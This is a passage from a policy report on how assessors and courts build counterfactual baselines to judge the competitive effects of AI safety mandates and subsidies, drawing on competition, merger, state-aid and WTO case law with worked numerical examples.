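of the original benefit. The full model gives a 32% loss of consumer surplus in the long run, excluding the value of better privacy. If the GDPR caused only half of the fall in entry, the loss would be much smaller.

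### Building a weighted comparison group

Sometimes no single market resembles the covered one, but a mixture of several does. The synthetic control method assigns each comparison market a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted average matches the covered market as closely as possible before the measure. The average after the measure, calculated with the same weights, is the estimated baseline. In this invented example, a rule takes effect in year 4.

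| Price | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered market | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Market A | 12 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Market B | 9 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 |
| One-third A, two-thirds B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The mixture's price matches the covered market's exactly for three years and then falls to 5, so the rule appears to have raised the price by 1. Difference-in-differences, using only years 3 and 4, would have given an estimate of 2 with market A as the comparison and 0.5 with market B.

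The method still assumes that the rule does not affect markets A and B. That assumption is especially doubtful when an assessor compares firms instead of markets, because the firms whose prices best match the covered firm's are likely to be its closest rivals. A close match before the rule can therefore be a sign that the rule will affect the comparison firms too. The match also has to use data from before anyone expected the rule, or the baseline will include early compliance.

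To check whether a gap of 1 could be chance, the assessor repeats the calculation for each comparison market as if it were the one with the rule. If the real gap is the largest, that is some evidence of an effect. With two comparison markets, the real gap would be the largest by chance one time in three. The usual standard of one in twenty requires at least 19 comparison markets, which an assessor of AI rules will rarely have.

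### The mistake of holding concentration constant

Markets differ in many ways, so economists add control variables to their comparisons. If a mandate or subsidy drives firms out, controlling for concentration removes part of its effect, because concentration is one of its results. Concentration is a tempting control because markets with fewer firms tend to have higher prices.

Suppose 100 similar local markets each have four or five firms, and half of the markets adopt a mandate. The mandate raises running costs, which adds 0.5 to the price. It also makes the fifth firm much more likely to leave, and its exit adds another 2.

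| | Markets with five firms | Markets with four firms | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 40, at a price of 10 | 10, at a price of 12 | 10.4 |
| Mandate | 10, at a price of 10.5 | 40, at a price of 12.5 | 12.1 |

The averages show that the mandate raised the price by 1.7. A regression that holds the number of firms constant gives only 0.5, because it compares five-firm markets with each other and four-firm markets with each other. It leaves out the 1.2 increase caused by firms exiting, which is the effect on competition that the assessor wants to measure.

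The 0.5 is also not a safe estimate of the effect through running costs, because the example assumes that the markets are otherwise alike. In practice, a market that keeps five firms despite a mandate probably has unusually strong demand, which raises prices. Comparing it with an ordinary five-firm market would then count that price increase as an effect of the mandate.

The same problem arises with any control that the measure can change, such as market shares, revenue or the number of models released. An assessor can safely control for the level of concentration from before firms expected the measure. The assessor can also reasonably report how much of the effect came through firms' exit, as long as the full effect of 1.7 comes first.

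### Modeling the whole industry

If there is no usable comparison group, the remaining option is a structural model, which uses estimates of the firms' costs to calculate what they would have done without the measure. Entry, exit and prices can all respond in the model, so it can give a free-entry comparison, but the results depend on the modeler's assumptions about how firms compete.

Ryan's study of American cement plants, cited earlier for its result on existing firms, shows how this works. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required extra environmental certification for new plants, while regulators took another 12 years to finish the new emission limits. Ryan therefore expected the law to raise the cost of entering the industry, but not the cost of making cement.

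Nobody publishes what it costs to enter an industry, so Ryan inferred it from firms' behavior. Ryan first described what firms did in different situations, such as how often a new one entered when its potential rivals had a certain capacity, and then found the costs that made those choices profitable. If firms almost never built a plant that was expected to earn $50 million over its life, entry must usually cost more than $50 million. Ryan did this separately for the years before and after 1990 and found that the average entry cost rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million. The chance that a potential entrant could get in for less than $50 million fell from 9.6% to 3.8%.

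Ryan then simulated a typical local market under both sets of entry costs, starting with two existing firms. The market had four firms in 78 of 200 periods with the higher costs, compared with 132 with the lower costs, and the average price was $68.36 a ton instead of $66.82. Customers lost about $63 million in present value. The largest existing firm gained about $33 million, far more than the $5 million to $10 million that the industry expected operating permits to cost. Compliance costs alone would have made that firm look like a loser from the law. In a market that started with no firms, however, producers lost too, because each had to pay the higher entry cost, so rules introduced early in an industry's life may not benefit the same firms.

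The headline estimate of the total loss is $810 million to $3.2 billion. The lower figure multiplies a loss of $30 million per market by 27 markets. Its standard error is $486 million, so a conventional 95% range would include zero. The upper figure multiplies the loss in the empty market by 27, as though the country had to rebuild its cement industry from nothing, and Ryan writes that this figure has little merit. Neither figure includes the benefits of cleaner air.

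The entry cost is uncertain too. Industry sources thought certification would add $5 million to $10 million to the cost of a new plant, while the model's estimate is around $40 million. The industry figure may leave out the cost of delay and the risk of refusal. But the standard error on the model's estimate is $21 million, so the industry figure can't be ruled out. The estimate also relies on only 15 entries before 1990 and four after. It is in effect a before-and-after comparison of costs, so it would attribute to the law anything else that discouraged new plants after 1990. For instance, imports roughly tripled between 1991 and 1998, which could have discouraged entry. Ryan's 2005 working paper partly addresses this problem by showing that production costs didn't change significantly after 1990, which is evidence against some other shock to costs.

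Economists have used similar models for subsidies. *Detection and Impact of Industrial Subsidies* (Kalouptsidi, 2018) estimated that Chinese government support lowered shipyards' costs by 13% to 20%. The government did not publish most of these subsidies, so the study had to infer them. If a shipyard builds more than its known costs would justify at the going price, it is probably subsidized. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) extended this approach to firms' entry, exit and investment, using data on individual firms from 1998 to 2014. Its model treats production, investment and entry subsidies, and later efforts to consolidate the industry, as separate policies. It can therefore estimate the effect of each, which a comparison of total output before and after the program could not do.

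Shipbuilding also shows why a comparison with rivals would have failed. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese Shipbuilding Industrial Policy*, which summarizes a 2019 version of the research, three-quarters of the growth in China's market share came at the expense of Korean and Japanese firms. Suppose the subsidies let Chinese yards build 40 more ships a year, and 30 of those orders would otherwise have gone to Korea and Japan. A difference-in-differences comparison with Korean and Japanese yards would put the effect at 70 ships a year, when the subsidies actually raised Chinese output by 40 and world output by 10.

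The estimates also depend on modeling choices. Kalouptsidi valued the cost reduction at $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion, while ChinaTalk puts the cost of all subsidies from 2006 to 2013 at $90 billion. The two figures are compatible because the larger one covers more kinds of support, but anyone who quotes either should say what it includes.

### What carries over to AI

The cement, medicine and web-vendor studies all suggest that cost-raising rules tend to favor large, established firms. This is a reason to look for the same pattern in AI, but a weak basis for predicting it. The privacy law applied to companies of every size, and the cement rules most burdened firms that had not yet entered the market. California and New York exempt smaller developers from their heavier duties, so the older studies are a better guide to the European duties, which don't depend on revenue.

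The sizes of the effects Ryan found for cement don't apply to frontier AI. Cement is expensive to ship, so Ryan had 27 regional markets to study, with two decades of data and a technology that barely changed. The simulations also assume that demand doesn't grow. The few frontier AI developers sell much the same products everywhere, leaving no comparable set of regional markets to study, and their market changes far too quickly for a model that assumes stable demand.

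The app study is more relevant to the many companies that build products on other developers' models. Entry is cheap there and success is hard to predict, so a rule could do most of its damage by preventing products from being launched. Training a frontier model costs so much that investors examine each attempt closely, and there is less reason to think that the developers a rule kept out would have been as good as the ones that entered.

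The methods for finding hidden subsidies could in principle detect cheap computing time or electricity for AI developers. But these methods need data on what firms produce and at what price, and developers keep their computing contracts private.

For the rules now taking effect, the most useful step is to collect data early. Before Illinois's audits begin, an assessor could record prices, safety spending, new entrants and abandoned projects for developers of all sizes and the companies that buy from them. Developers already expect the audits and may have changed their spending in response, so the assessor would still need their older budgets for a baseline without that effect.

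## Tests in competition and merger cases

Competition courts regularly decide what a market would have looked like if a company had acted differently. If a dominant firm cuts off a rival, for example, a court may compare the actual market with one in which the firm kept supplying that rival under the same law. Safety mandates and subsidies are government actions, so an assessor of a mandate has to estimate how every company would act without that law. The courts' rules on proof are therefore more useful to an assessor than the courts' choice of baselines.

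No court appears to have applied these rules to an AI safety law as of early December 2026. The leading cases concern phones, chips, payment cards and telephone networks.

### How a safety rule can come before a competition court

In these cases, a safety law is most likely to matter as background. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant firms from abusing their position. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) list licensing and authorization requirements among the barriers to entry that can help prove dominance. A lasting market share of 50% or more is normally enough on its own to prove dominance, and dominance is unlikely below 40%. So if a mandate drives out competitors and a developer's share rises from 35% to 55%, the developer may take on new duties under Article 102. The Commission warns,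 however, that high shares are weaker evidence of dominance in fast-growing markets, where they may not last.

A company may also argue that the state required its conduct. In the EU, this defense works only if legislation imposes the conduct or removes any possibility of competing. Deutsche Telekom lost on this point in 2010. The German regulator had set the price that rivals paid to use Deutsche Telekom's network, but the company could still have raised its own retail prices to leave them a workable margin.

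American courts exempt some conduct that a state has authorized, under a doctrine called state-action immunity. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in Midcal, a private company must show that the state clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition and that it actively supervises the conduct. The state doesn't have to compel the conduct, so in that respect the American rule is more generous than the European one. But supervision is a real hurdle. In 2015 the Court refused immunity to North Carolina's dental board, which practicing dentists controlled and which had told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. A state AI testing board run by the leading developers could have the same problem. (State-action immunity doesn't cover duties under federal law. There, courts ask whether Congress meant to displace the antitrust laws.)

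Companies are largely free to lobby for a law that hurts their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in the Noerr case in 1961, after railroads campaigned for laws against truckers. The protection doesn't cover a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to burden a competitor.

The immunity also doesn't cover everything that later influences a law. In Allied Tube (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a private association's meeting to keep plastic pipe out of its safety code, which many governments routinely adopted. The Supreme Court refused them immunity. The jury had awarded damages only for the harm the code caused by itself, not for the harm caused by governments writing it into law. The baseline for damages therefore assumed that those laws would still exist, even though the same meeting had influenced them.

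EU law is stricter about how companies deal with regulators. According to Bernitsas' *European Commission Adopts Its First Guidelines On Exclusionary Abuse Of Dominance* (2026), a dominant firm may depart from fair competition by misleading authorities or misusing regulatory procedures to keep competitors out. A dominant developer that gave a safety agency false test results about a rival's model would probably be doing this.

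### Realistic alternatives in European law

The EU courts expressly require a counterfactual when they judge the effects of agreements between companies. In the MasterCard case, banks charged one another a default fee on cross-border card payments, and shops ended up paying it. The Commission found that the fee restricted competition, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, upheld the finding in 2014.

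Competition Bulletin's *MasterCard miffed as CJEU dismisses appeal* distinguishes two standards in the Court's judgment. MasterCard argued that its network could not work without the fee. The Court needed only a realistic and economically viable alternative to reject that defense. The standard was higher for deciding whether the fee restricted competition, because the Court also had to consider the actual context in which the banks would have competed.

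The alternative was a network with no default fee, in which banks could not set their own fees after a customer had paid. The Court accepted it as likely, partly because nobody had argued that MasterCard would rather let its network collapse. Assessors of AI rules could use the same reasoning. They would need a reason to think that a developer would have survived by, say, sharing a testing laboratory with a rival, not just that it could have.

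For dominant firms, the Commission's older guidance allowed the baseline to be either the absence of the conduct or another realistic alternative in line with established business practices, according to the passage quoted in Chillin'Competition's *Is the counterfactual relevant under Article 102 TFEU?* The choice can change the result. Suppose a dominant developer gives a discount to customers who use only its models, and rivals have 10% of sales. Rivals would have 30% if there were no discount and 20% if the developer gave everyone an unconditional discount. The conduct reduces rivals' share by 20 percentage points against the first baseline and 10 against the second.

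That guidance lapsed on October 10, 2026, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026). In the new Guidelines, the European Commission notes that authorities often just compare the market before and after the conduct. They may use a hypothetical alternative that includes foreseeable developments, and one credible alternative may be enough. They may also use no hypothetical alternative at all, particularly if the conduct itself has made it very hard to tell what caused the changes in the market. Truth on the Market's *Competing Too Well* (2026) criticizes this last option as part of a broader tendency to intervene against successful firms.

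For AI, the before-and-after comparison seems the more serious weakness, because rapidly falling prices could hide damage to competition. An authority would need the version of the test that allows for foreseeable developments.

When an abuse combines several practices, the baseline has to remove all of them. In Google Shopping, Google displayed its own price-comparison results in prominent boxes while its algorithms pushed rival comparison sites down the page. The Commission had not objected to either practice alone. Google submitted studies suggesting that rivals' traffic would hardly have changed without the boxes. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that such studies could not measure the effect of the combination, because the algorithms were still pushing rivals down the page. The Court also held that the Commission does not always have to construct a counterfactual, though a company may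 present one in its defense.

### Causation without a counterfactual

The Court of Justice applied the same approach to Google Android on July 2, 2026. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to preinstall Google Search and the Chrome browser, and promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. The Commission found these conditions abusive. The Court upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion, according to its press release, *Google Android* (2026).

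Google had also paid some phone makers and network operators a share of its advertising revenue if they preinstalled no competing search service. A lower court had found that the Commission had not proved these payments abusive. Google therefore argued that the payments would have continued without the preinstallation conditions and could have kept rivals off phones by themselves. If so, the conditions had no effect of their own.

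The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Judgment of the Court* (2026). An authority has to assess conduct in the circumstances that actually existed, including the payments, lawful or not. The lower court had found that the payments and the conditions complemented each other and that their effects were inseparable. The Court of Justice considered that separating them artificially would ignore the context and make it impossible to prove an abuse from concrete evidence.

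That last reason concerns who should suffer from a lack of evidence. It is sensible for a court that has to reach a verdict, but it doesn't help measure how large the separate effects were. An assessor advising a government on which of two measures to repeal still needs an estimate for each, or a statement that the data can't provide one.

Google argued more broadly that the conditions paid for Android. Phone makers got the operating system and the app store free, and in return Google got its search engine and browser onto phones. Without the conditions, Google might have charged for Android or closed it to others, and rivals might have had fewer opportunities. A trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that the Commission could not know whether competition had suffered unless it examined such alternatives. Gigaset, a phone maker, said that free Android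 had helped it enter the market. Opera also supported Google, even though its browser competes with Chrome. It argued that the Commission had assumed that Google could keep Android free and open without the conditions.

The Court of Justice held that the Commission must prove a causal link but can use a range of evidence to do so, and does not have to use a counterfactual. The Commission only has to show that the conduct was capable of excluding rivals. The benefits of free Android belonged to a later stage, at which Google had to prove that they justified its conduct. A dominant firm that relies on such benefits must show that they outweigh the harm, that the conduct produces them and is necessary to achieve them, and that effective competition survives. A counterfactual can still matter at that stage, but the firm has to prove what would have happened without the conduct.

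Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, the law professor who wrote the Chillin'Competition post in 2021, had already argued against this approach. EU law requires the effects to be attributable to the conduct, and he saw no way to show this without considering the market in the absence of that conduct. He also saw no reason for "competition" and "effects" to have a different meaning for dominant firms than for agreements and mergers. In *Google Android*, Van Gerven, Leslie and colleagues ask how the Court can require authorities to consider all relevant circumstances yet let the Commission set aside the free licensing model as a whole. They contrast the judgment with the Qualcomm case, in which a lower EU court annulled the Commission's decision for overlooking a relevant circumstance.

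### Two causes that would each be enough

Courts often use a but-for test, under which conduct caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. The legal scholar Elias Deutscher illustrates this in *Causation and Counterfactual Analysis in Abuse of Dominance Cases* with a man who sets fire to a colleague's house just as a wildfire arrives. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so under the but-for test neither caused its destruction.

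Deutscher thinks that the EU's General Court made this mistake in Qualcomm. Qualcomm paid Apple $2 billion to $3 billion between 2011 and 2016 on condition that Apple bought all its mobile data chips from Qualcomm. The Commission fined Qualcomm almost €1 billion. In 2022 the General Court annulled the decision, partly because no other supplier could have met Apple's technical requirements for most of the iPhones in question, so Apple would have bought from Qualcomm with or without the payments.

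Deutscher replies that high barriers to entry and the payments may each have been enough to keep rivals out. The payments may also have reinforced those barriers, which could help explain why no suitable rival existed. A strict but-for test would give dominant firms the most freedom in markets that are already the hardest to enter, and frontier AI may be one of them.

The comparison with the two fires has a weakness, however. The man's fire would clearly have burned the house down, but the payments could only exclude a chipmaker that was able to compete or might have become able to. Deutscher's argument therefore needs evidence, for example that a chipmaker abandoned a suitable design because it had no hope of selling to Apple. Without such evidence, the General Court's conclusion is reasonable.

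The practical solution is for an assessor to remove the causes both separately and together. Suppose rivals have 10% of a market in which the leading firm uses exclusive contracts and ties two products together. If the firm gave up only one practice, rivals would still have 10%, but if it gave up both, they would have 40%. The but-for effect of each practice is zero, while their joint effect is 30 percentage points. The same problem arises in the earlier example of two states that require the same report. An estimate of zero is correct for someone who can change only one of the two causes, but it doesn't show that either cause is harmless.

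### What American courts require

The leading American case on causation is the federal government's suit against Microsoft, which an appeals court decided in 2001. Microsoft had acted against Netscape's browser and the Java programming technology. These might one day have let software run on any operating system and so weakened Windows, but nobody could show that they would have. The court held that the government did not have to reconstruct how the technology would have developed, because requiring this would encourage monopolists to exclude new rivals early. It was enough that the products were plausible threats at the time and that excluding such threats was reasonably capable of contributing significantly to Microsoft's monopoly.

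The same court wanted clearer evidence of causation before it would approve breaking up the company, so the standard of proof depends on the remedy the government seeks. This principle is useful for AI policy too, because collecting more data requires less proof than repealing a law.

Private claimants seeking damages must also show that the violation was a material cause of their loss, though not necessarily the only one, and estimate what they would have earned or paid without it. Courts accept an approximate amount, since the wrongdoer created the uncertainty, but the estimate has to isolate the effect of the unlawful conduct. In Comcast v. Behrend (2013), cable subscribers alleged four kinds of harm, and their expert calculated damages of about $876 million from all four together. The trial judge had accepted only one of the four as suitable for a class action. The Supreme Court rejected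 the model because it didn't separate that one from the rest.

In Google Android, by contrast, the Commission benefited because nobody could separate the effects, and it only had to show that the conduct could exclude rivals. The subscribers' model in Comcast failed because it did not separate the effects, which it had to do because they wanted compensation for a particular harm. EU law also requires a counterfactual when victims claim damages, because compensation must put them in the position they would have been in without the infringement.

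Trinko (2004) shows how regulation can weaken an American antitrust case. A 1996 law required Verizon to share its telephone network with rivals. When Verizon failed to fill their orders properly, regulators made it pay $3 million to the government and $10 million to the rivals. A customer of one rival then sued Verizon under antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled for Verizon. The 1996 law had left antitrust law in force, but antitrust law imposes only a very limited duty to help competitors. The Court also reasoned that antitrust enforcement adds little where a regulator already exists to prevent and correct harm to competition.

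That second reason would be weak for most AI safety laws. An official who receives reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53 looks for catastrophic risks and has no particular responsibility for ensuring that rivals get fair access to a platform. The first reason doesn't depend on what the regulator does, so it would still help a developer that refused to deal with its competitors.

### Describing a market without a merger

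A merger authority usually decides before the companies combine, so it has to compare two futures, one with the merger and one without. Under its 2021 merger guidelines, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can use a baseline more competitive than today's market in a short first investigation, if there is a realistic prospect of that competition. In an in-depth investigation, the CMA uses the most likely conditions of competition without the merger. It doesn't try to predict every detail, and it often uses today's conditions as the baseline.

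The US agencies also compare what is likely to happen with and without a deal, but under their 2023 guidelines they can start by presuming that a merger is harmful if it would make an already concentrated market significantly more concentrated. The companies then have to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that market shares exaggerate a company's strength. In General Dynamics (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a merger of coal producers because one of them had already committed most of its reserves under long-term contracts and could not compete much for new business. A developer with a popular model but no access to computing power for the next one might make a similar argument.

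Companies also sometimes argue that the firm for sale would have closed anyway. The CMA asks whether the firm was likely to leave the market and, if so, whether it or its assets would have gone to a buyer that threatened competition less. The American test is stricter. The firm must face a grave probability of failure, have little or no prospect of reorganizing, and have tried in good faith to find another buyer.

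A safety mandate can change the outcome of such a case. In the earlier Cournot example, the audit duty drives out one of five firms and raises the price by 2. Now suppose two of the five propose to merge as the duty begins. If the baseline is the market before the duty, the merger appears to raise the price by 2. If the baseline includes the duty, one firm would have left anyway, so the market has four competitors and the same price with or without the merger. The second baseline is correct for judging the merger, because blocking the deal would not repeal the law. The authority would still have to check that the firm for sale is the one that would have closed, since companies have an incentive to blame a new law for a sale they already wanted.

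### How the tests compare

| Type of case | Who must prove what | How likely the alternative must be | Existing regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, dominant firm | The authority proves that the conduct can exclude rivals; the firm proves any justification | The authority may not need an alternative, but one it uses must be credible | Stays in the baseline as context; a defense only if it leaves no room for competition |
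| EU, effects of an agreement | The authority or claimant proves harm compared with a market without the agreement | Likely in the actual context | Stays in the baseline |
| US, government monopolization case | The government proves a reasonable capability to contribute significantly to monopoly power | No full reconstruction for liability; clearer proof for a breakup | Stays, and may be a reason for the court not to intervene |
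| US, private damages | The claimant proves its injury and a reasonable estimate of the amount | The injury must be more likely than not; the amount can be approximate | Stays, even if the defendant lobbied for it |
| UK merger, in-depth | The CMA proves that a substantial loss of competition is more likely than not | The most likely conditions | Stays, with any likely changes that matter |
| US merger | The government proves a probable loss of competition, often with a presumption; the companies rebut it | Reasonably probable, with strict proof that a firm would have failed | Stays, with its effect on each firm's future strength |

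Regulation stays in the baseline in every row, because the court or authority is ruling on a company and can't repeal the law. An assessor who copies any of these baselines to judge a safety mandate will therefore include the mandate in both the actual and the counterfactual scenario and find that it had no effect.

### A platform that tests its rivals

Suppose a law requires every AI agent sold to businesses to pass a recognized safety test, but lets the seller choose which one. The dominant developer runs a platform through which ten rivals sell their agents. When the law takes effect, the developer announces that it will accept only its own test, which also satisfies the law. The developer's test costs $3 million, while an independent laboratory offers a recognized test for $1 million. A year later, four of the ten rivals remain on the platform, compared with eight of ten on a similar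 platform that accepts any recognized test.

A before-and-after comparison would attribute the loss of six rivals to the developer. If the baseline includes the law, the developer is responsible for four, because the other two would have failed any recognized test. Even four may be too many if some rivals moved their business to the second platform and helped others there to survive, because that interference would have raised the comparison figure.

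In Europe, the developer could not rely on state compulsion as a defence, because the law left the choice of test open. If the law had named the developer's own test, the developer could probably have defended requiring it, but not necessarily the price it charged or any delay in testing its rivals. In the United States, state-action immunity would require a clear state policy of letting one company exclude others, which a state law that only requires some test is unlikely to express. It would also require officials to supervise how the developer ran its test.

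In the Android case, which is a partial parallel, the Commission accepted that Google could set compatibility requirements for devices that carried its own apps, but objected when Google extended them to devices that did not. By analogy, a developer can more easily defend a safety test for agents on its own platform than a demand that rivals use the same test for everything they sell elsewhere. But the developer is also judging its own competitors. Bernitsas reports that the Commission treats some rules as harmful by their very nature, including rules that a body with both regulatory and commercial functions uses to deny its competitors access to a market. It is unclear whether a private developer with no official role in law would count as such a body.

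In Europe, the developer would have to prove any claim that its test was safer. Good evidence would be dangerous agents that passed the independent test but failed the developer's, along with proof that the developer's own agents also face the developer's test. The developer would also have to explain why it couldn't let an independent laboratory run the stricter test.

An American court might start from a different baseline. The developer could argue that it had no duty to admit rivals, so the realistic baseline is a platform closed to them. After Trinko that argument is strong, though less so if the developer had ended a profitable arrangement just to weaken its competitors. Google's similar argument in the Android case, about software tools it could lawfully have withheld, failed.

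Suppose the excluded rivals win anyway, and one of them would have earned $5 million on the platform before paying for a test. The law would have required it to spend $1 million on a recognized test, so its loss is $4 million. American law triples that to $12 million. The two rivals that would have failed any recognized test get nothing.

None of this measures the effect of the law itself. If the developer introduced its test only because of the law, ten rivals would have stayed on the platform without the law, and the law's effect is a loss of six. If the developer would have required the test anyway, only four would have stayed, and the law's effect is zero. In the first case, the loss of six already includes the four for which a court would hold the developer responsible, so adding the two figures would count those four twice.

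## Tests for subsidies

Unlike a competition case, a subsidy case is about the government's own action, so the baseline is the market without the payment. Assessing AI policy is therefore more like applying subsidy law than competition law.

The tests for a subsidy are whether the money changed what the recipient did and whether that change harmed rivals. Suppose a government pays a developer to build a center that tests models for dangerous abilities, and the developer would not have built it otherwise. The money has changed the developer's behavior, but rivals lose nothing if the developer still sells the same amount at the same prices and on the same dates. If the center also shortens testing by a month, the developer can release each model a month earlier and take customers from rivals.

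A subsidy can also hurt rivals when it does not change the project it was meant for. A developer that would have built the center anyway now has spare cash, which it may spend on training or price cuts if it was short of money. If it could already borrow for everything it thought worthwhile, the grant only makes its shareholders richer.

European law examines the first question most closely, and world trade law the second.

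### The incentive effect in European law

The European Union generally forbids state aid that distorts competition, but the European Commission can approve aid that helps develop an economic activity. The aid must have an incentive effect, meaning that the recipient does something it would not otherwise have done, or would have done differently or on a smaller scale. The aid must not pay for costs that the recipient would have incurred anyway.

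This definition comes from the Commission's 2014 guidelines for farming and forestry, which the General Court (2026) applied in Úsovsko Agro. Under those guidelines, a company has to apply for aid before it starts work. A large company must also describe what it would do without the aid and supply supporting documents. Before granting the aid, the national authority checks that the description is genuine and reflects what mattered to the company when it made its decision.

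### Calculating the maximum aid

The funding gap is the amount by which a project falls short of paying for itself. To calculate it, an authority forecasts the project's costs and income, discounts future amounts at the return investors require, and adds everything up. Suppose a testing center costs €22 million to build, earns €11 million from outside customers a year later, and is then obsolete. If investors require 10%, the center's value to the developer is

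−22 + 11/1.10 = −€12 million,

so the funding gap is €12 million.

But the developer may have something better to do than nothing. Suppose that, without the grant, it would use the same engineers for a product worth €3 million. The net extra cost of choosing the center is then

3 − (−12) = €15 million,

and this is the most aid the developer can receive. With €15 million, the center is worth exactly as much to the developer as the product. Any more would be a gift.

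Each million the developer adds to the claimed value of its alternative product raises the maximum aid by a million. The authority therefore needs evidence that the developer really planned to make that product, such as a budget or a board paper.

The forecast of the center's useful life matters even more. If the center lasted a second year and earned €12.1 million that year, its value would rise to −€2 million and the maximum aid would fall to €5 million. AI hardware and testing methods age quickly and unpredictably, so a forecast made in good faith could easily be wrong by a year.

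The Commission faced the same difficulty with a road and rail link between Denmark and Germany. Lexxion's *Applying the Funding Gap Method to an Important Project* explains the calculation, which the General Court upheld in 2024. Without aid, the link would have returned 3.9% a year, while investors in comparable projects required 5.59%. The Commission found no realistic alternative project, partly because improved ferries could not carry trains, so it used the funding gap alone. It put the gap at about €1.6 billion, based on 40 years of operation.

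Ferry operators objected to the 40-year period, but the Court accepted that investors would not count on income after that, even though the structure might last much longer. Denmark must recalculate the gap within five years of opening and reduce its guarantees if the gap turns out to be smaller. A grant for a testing center could include a similar review, perhaps after one year instead of five.

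### A counterfactual submitted too late

Úsovsko Agro and a related Czech farming company received aid for orchards and irrigation in 2016 and 2017. The programs were for small and medium-sized companies, and officials had wrongly classified these two as eligible by size. Their applications therefore lacked the counterfactual that a large company has to provide. The companies first supplied one during a Commission investigation that began in 2021. The Commission refused to consider it and ordered the Czech Republic to recover the aid.

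The companies argued that this was too formalistic. In their view, the requirement to submit a counterfactual only gave national authorities a way to check applications, and the Commission should have examined whether the aid had changed the companies' behavior. They also pointed out that the guidelines expressly rule out an incentive effect when work starts before the application, but contain no such rule for a missing counterfactual.

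The General Court rejected these arguments on July 15, 2026. It held that a scenario drawn up after the application was "entirely lacking in credibility", because the authority must check the counterfactual before it grants the aid. The Court also reasoned that the Commission had to follow its own guidelines, and that an exception could be unfair to the companies' competitors. A government can ask the Commission to approve aid outside the guidelines in exceptional circumstances, but the Czech Republic had not.

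The Court had good reason to distrust a late account. Its ruling decides which party loses when nobody checked the aid's effect in time, but it does not establish that the aid had no effect. An assessor who wants to know what the aid achieved should still read a genuine 2016 board paper, even if the company only disclosed it in 2021.

How strict the test is also depends on the recipient. Femern, the company building the Danish link, never filed a formal application, and the General Court accepted this because Denmark had created the company solely for that project. An AI developer with many other projects would probably not get the same treatment.

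### When the law already requires the work

Now suppose a safety mandate requires the developer to build the testing center. It can no longer choose the €3 million product instead. The center is worth −€12 million with or without the grant, so the net extra cost is

−12 − (−12) = 0,

and the grant has no incentive effect. The developer still bears a heavy cost, but the mandate has already changed its behavior.

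This assumes that the developer stays in the market. Suppose the rest of its business is worth €40 million. Complying leaves it with €28 million, more than it would get by closing and pursuing the €3 million product, so it builds the center without help. But if the rest of the business is worth only €8 million, complying leaves it with −€4 million, and it would close unless it received at least €7 million. The grant would then keep a competitor in the market, much as the subsidy in the Cournot example kept a fifth firm in business. The authority would have to decide whether that was a proper purpose for the grant.

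Under the Commission's 2022 guidelines on aid for climate, environmental protection and energy, aid that only helps a company meet an EU standard has, in principle, no incentive effect. Aid can have an incentive effect if the company goes beyond the standard, or generally if it finishes the investment at least 18 months before a new standard takes effect. Aid that helps a company meet a national standard can also have an incentive effect if that standard is stricter than the EU's or if the EU has none.

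These guidelines don't cover AI testing, but they suggest how the Commission might reason. It would probably reject a grant for evaluations that the EU's AI Act already requires, but it could approve one for more demanding tests. It might also approve a grant for the center if only one country required it, even though the developer would have no more choice than under an EU law. The exception for national standards makes sense because it avoids discouraging countries from setting strict rules, but qualifying under it does not show that the grant changed what the developer did.

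An assessor has to specify which measure is under review. If the mandate is already law, the grant has no effect on the center. If a government adopts the mandate and the grant as one package, the baseline should exclude both, and the package may well be the reason the center exists.

### The British test

Britain's Subsidy Control Act 2022 has a similar test, but the public body that gives the subsidy applies it. The body must conclude that the subsidy will change the recipient's economic behavior in a way that would not happen otherwise. The subsidy should not normally cover costs the recipient would have funded itself. The body must also try to minimize harm to competition and investment within the United Kingdom, and the benefits should outweigh the harm.

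The Act therefore covers both questions, but its weakness is that the body that wants to give the subsidy also judges the evidence. The Competition and Markets Authority reviews the assessments for some larger subsidies, but its reports are advisory. A competitor can challenge a subsidy in the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

### Lost sales in world trade law

Under the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on subsidies, one country can challenge another's subsidy if it causes "serious prejudice", for example by making a foreign producer lose significant sales. The challenger has to prove that the subsidy was a "genuine and substantial" cause of the loss, but not that it was the only cause, or even the only substantial one. A WTO panel, the first body to hear a case, weighs the subsidy against other possible causes of the loss.

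The standard comes largely from two long disputes over support for Airbus and Boeing. In the first, the United States challenged the "launch aid" that European governments gave Airbus to develop new aircraft. *Flying High in a Plane* (Rubini and Crivelli 2020) describes how a panel found in 2016 that the aid was a genuine and substantial cause of lost sales through its "product effects". The aid had helped Airbus bring aircraft to market, and some of them won orders that might otherwise have gone to Boeing.

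The WTO test protects producers, so a finding of serious prejudice may show harm to a competitor without showing harm to competition. Boeing's losses, for example, don't show that airlines were worse off. Rubini and Crivelli cite simulations in which aircraft prices would have been 40% higher without Airbus, but they also cite work suggesting that Airbus's entry did harm by leaving each manufacturer with fewer sales over which to spread its costs. Nobody has settled the question with real data, largely because the companies' figures are confidential.

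Airbus and Boeing both received subsidies, which complicates the baseline. If Airbus loses an order to a subsidized Boeing aircraft, its own subsidy may be part of the reason it could compete for that order. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, recognized that a panel should consider whether the complaining country had subsidized its own product. The same problem would arise with AI developers that each receive cheap computing from their own governments.

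### Subsidies that bring a technology forward

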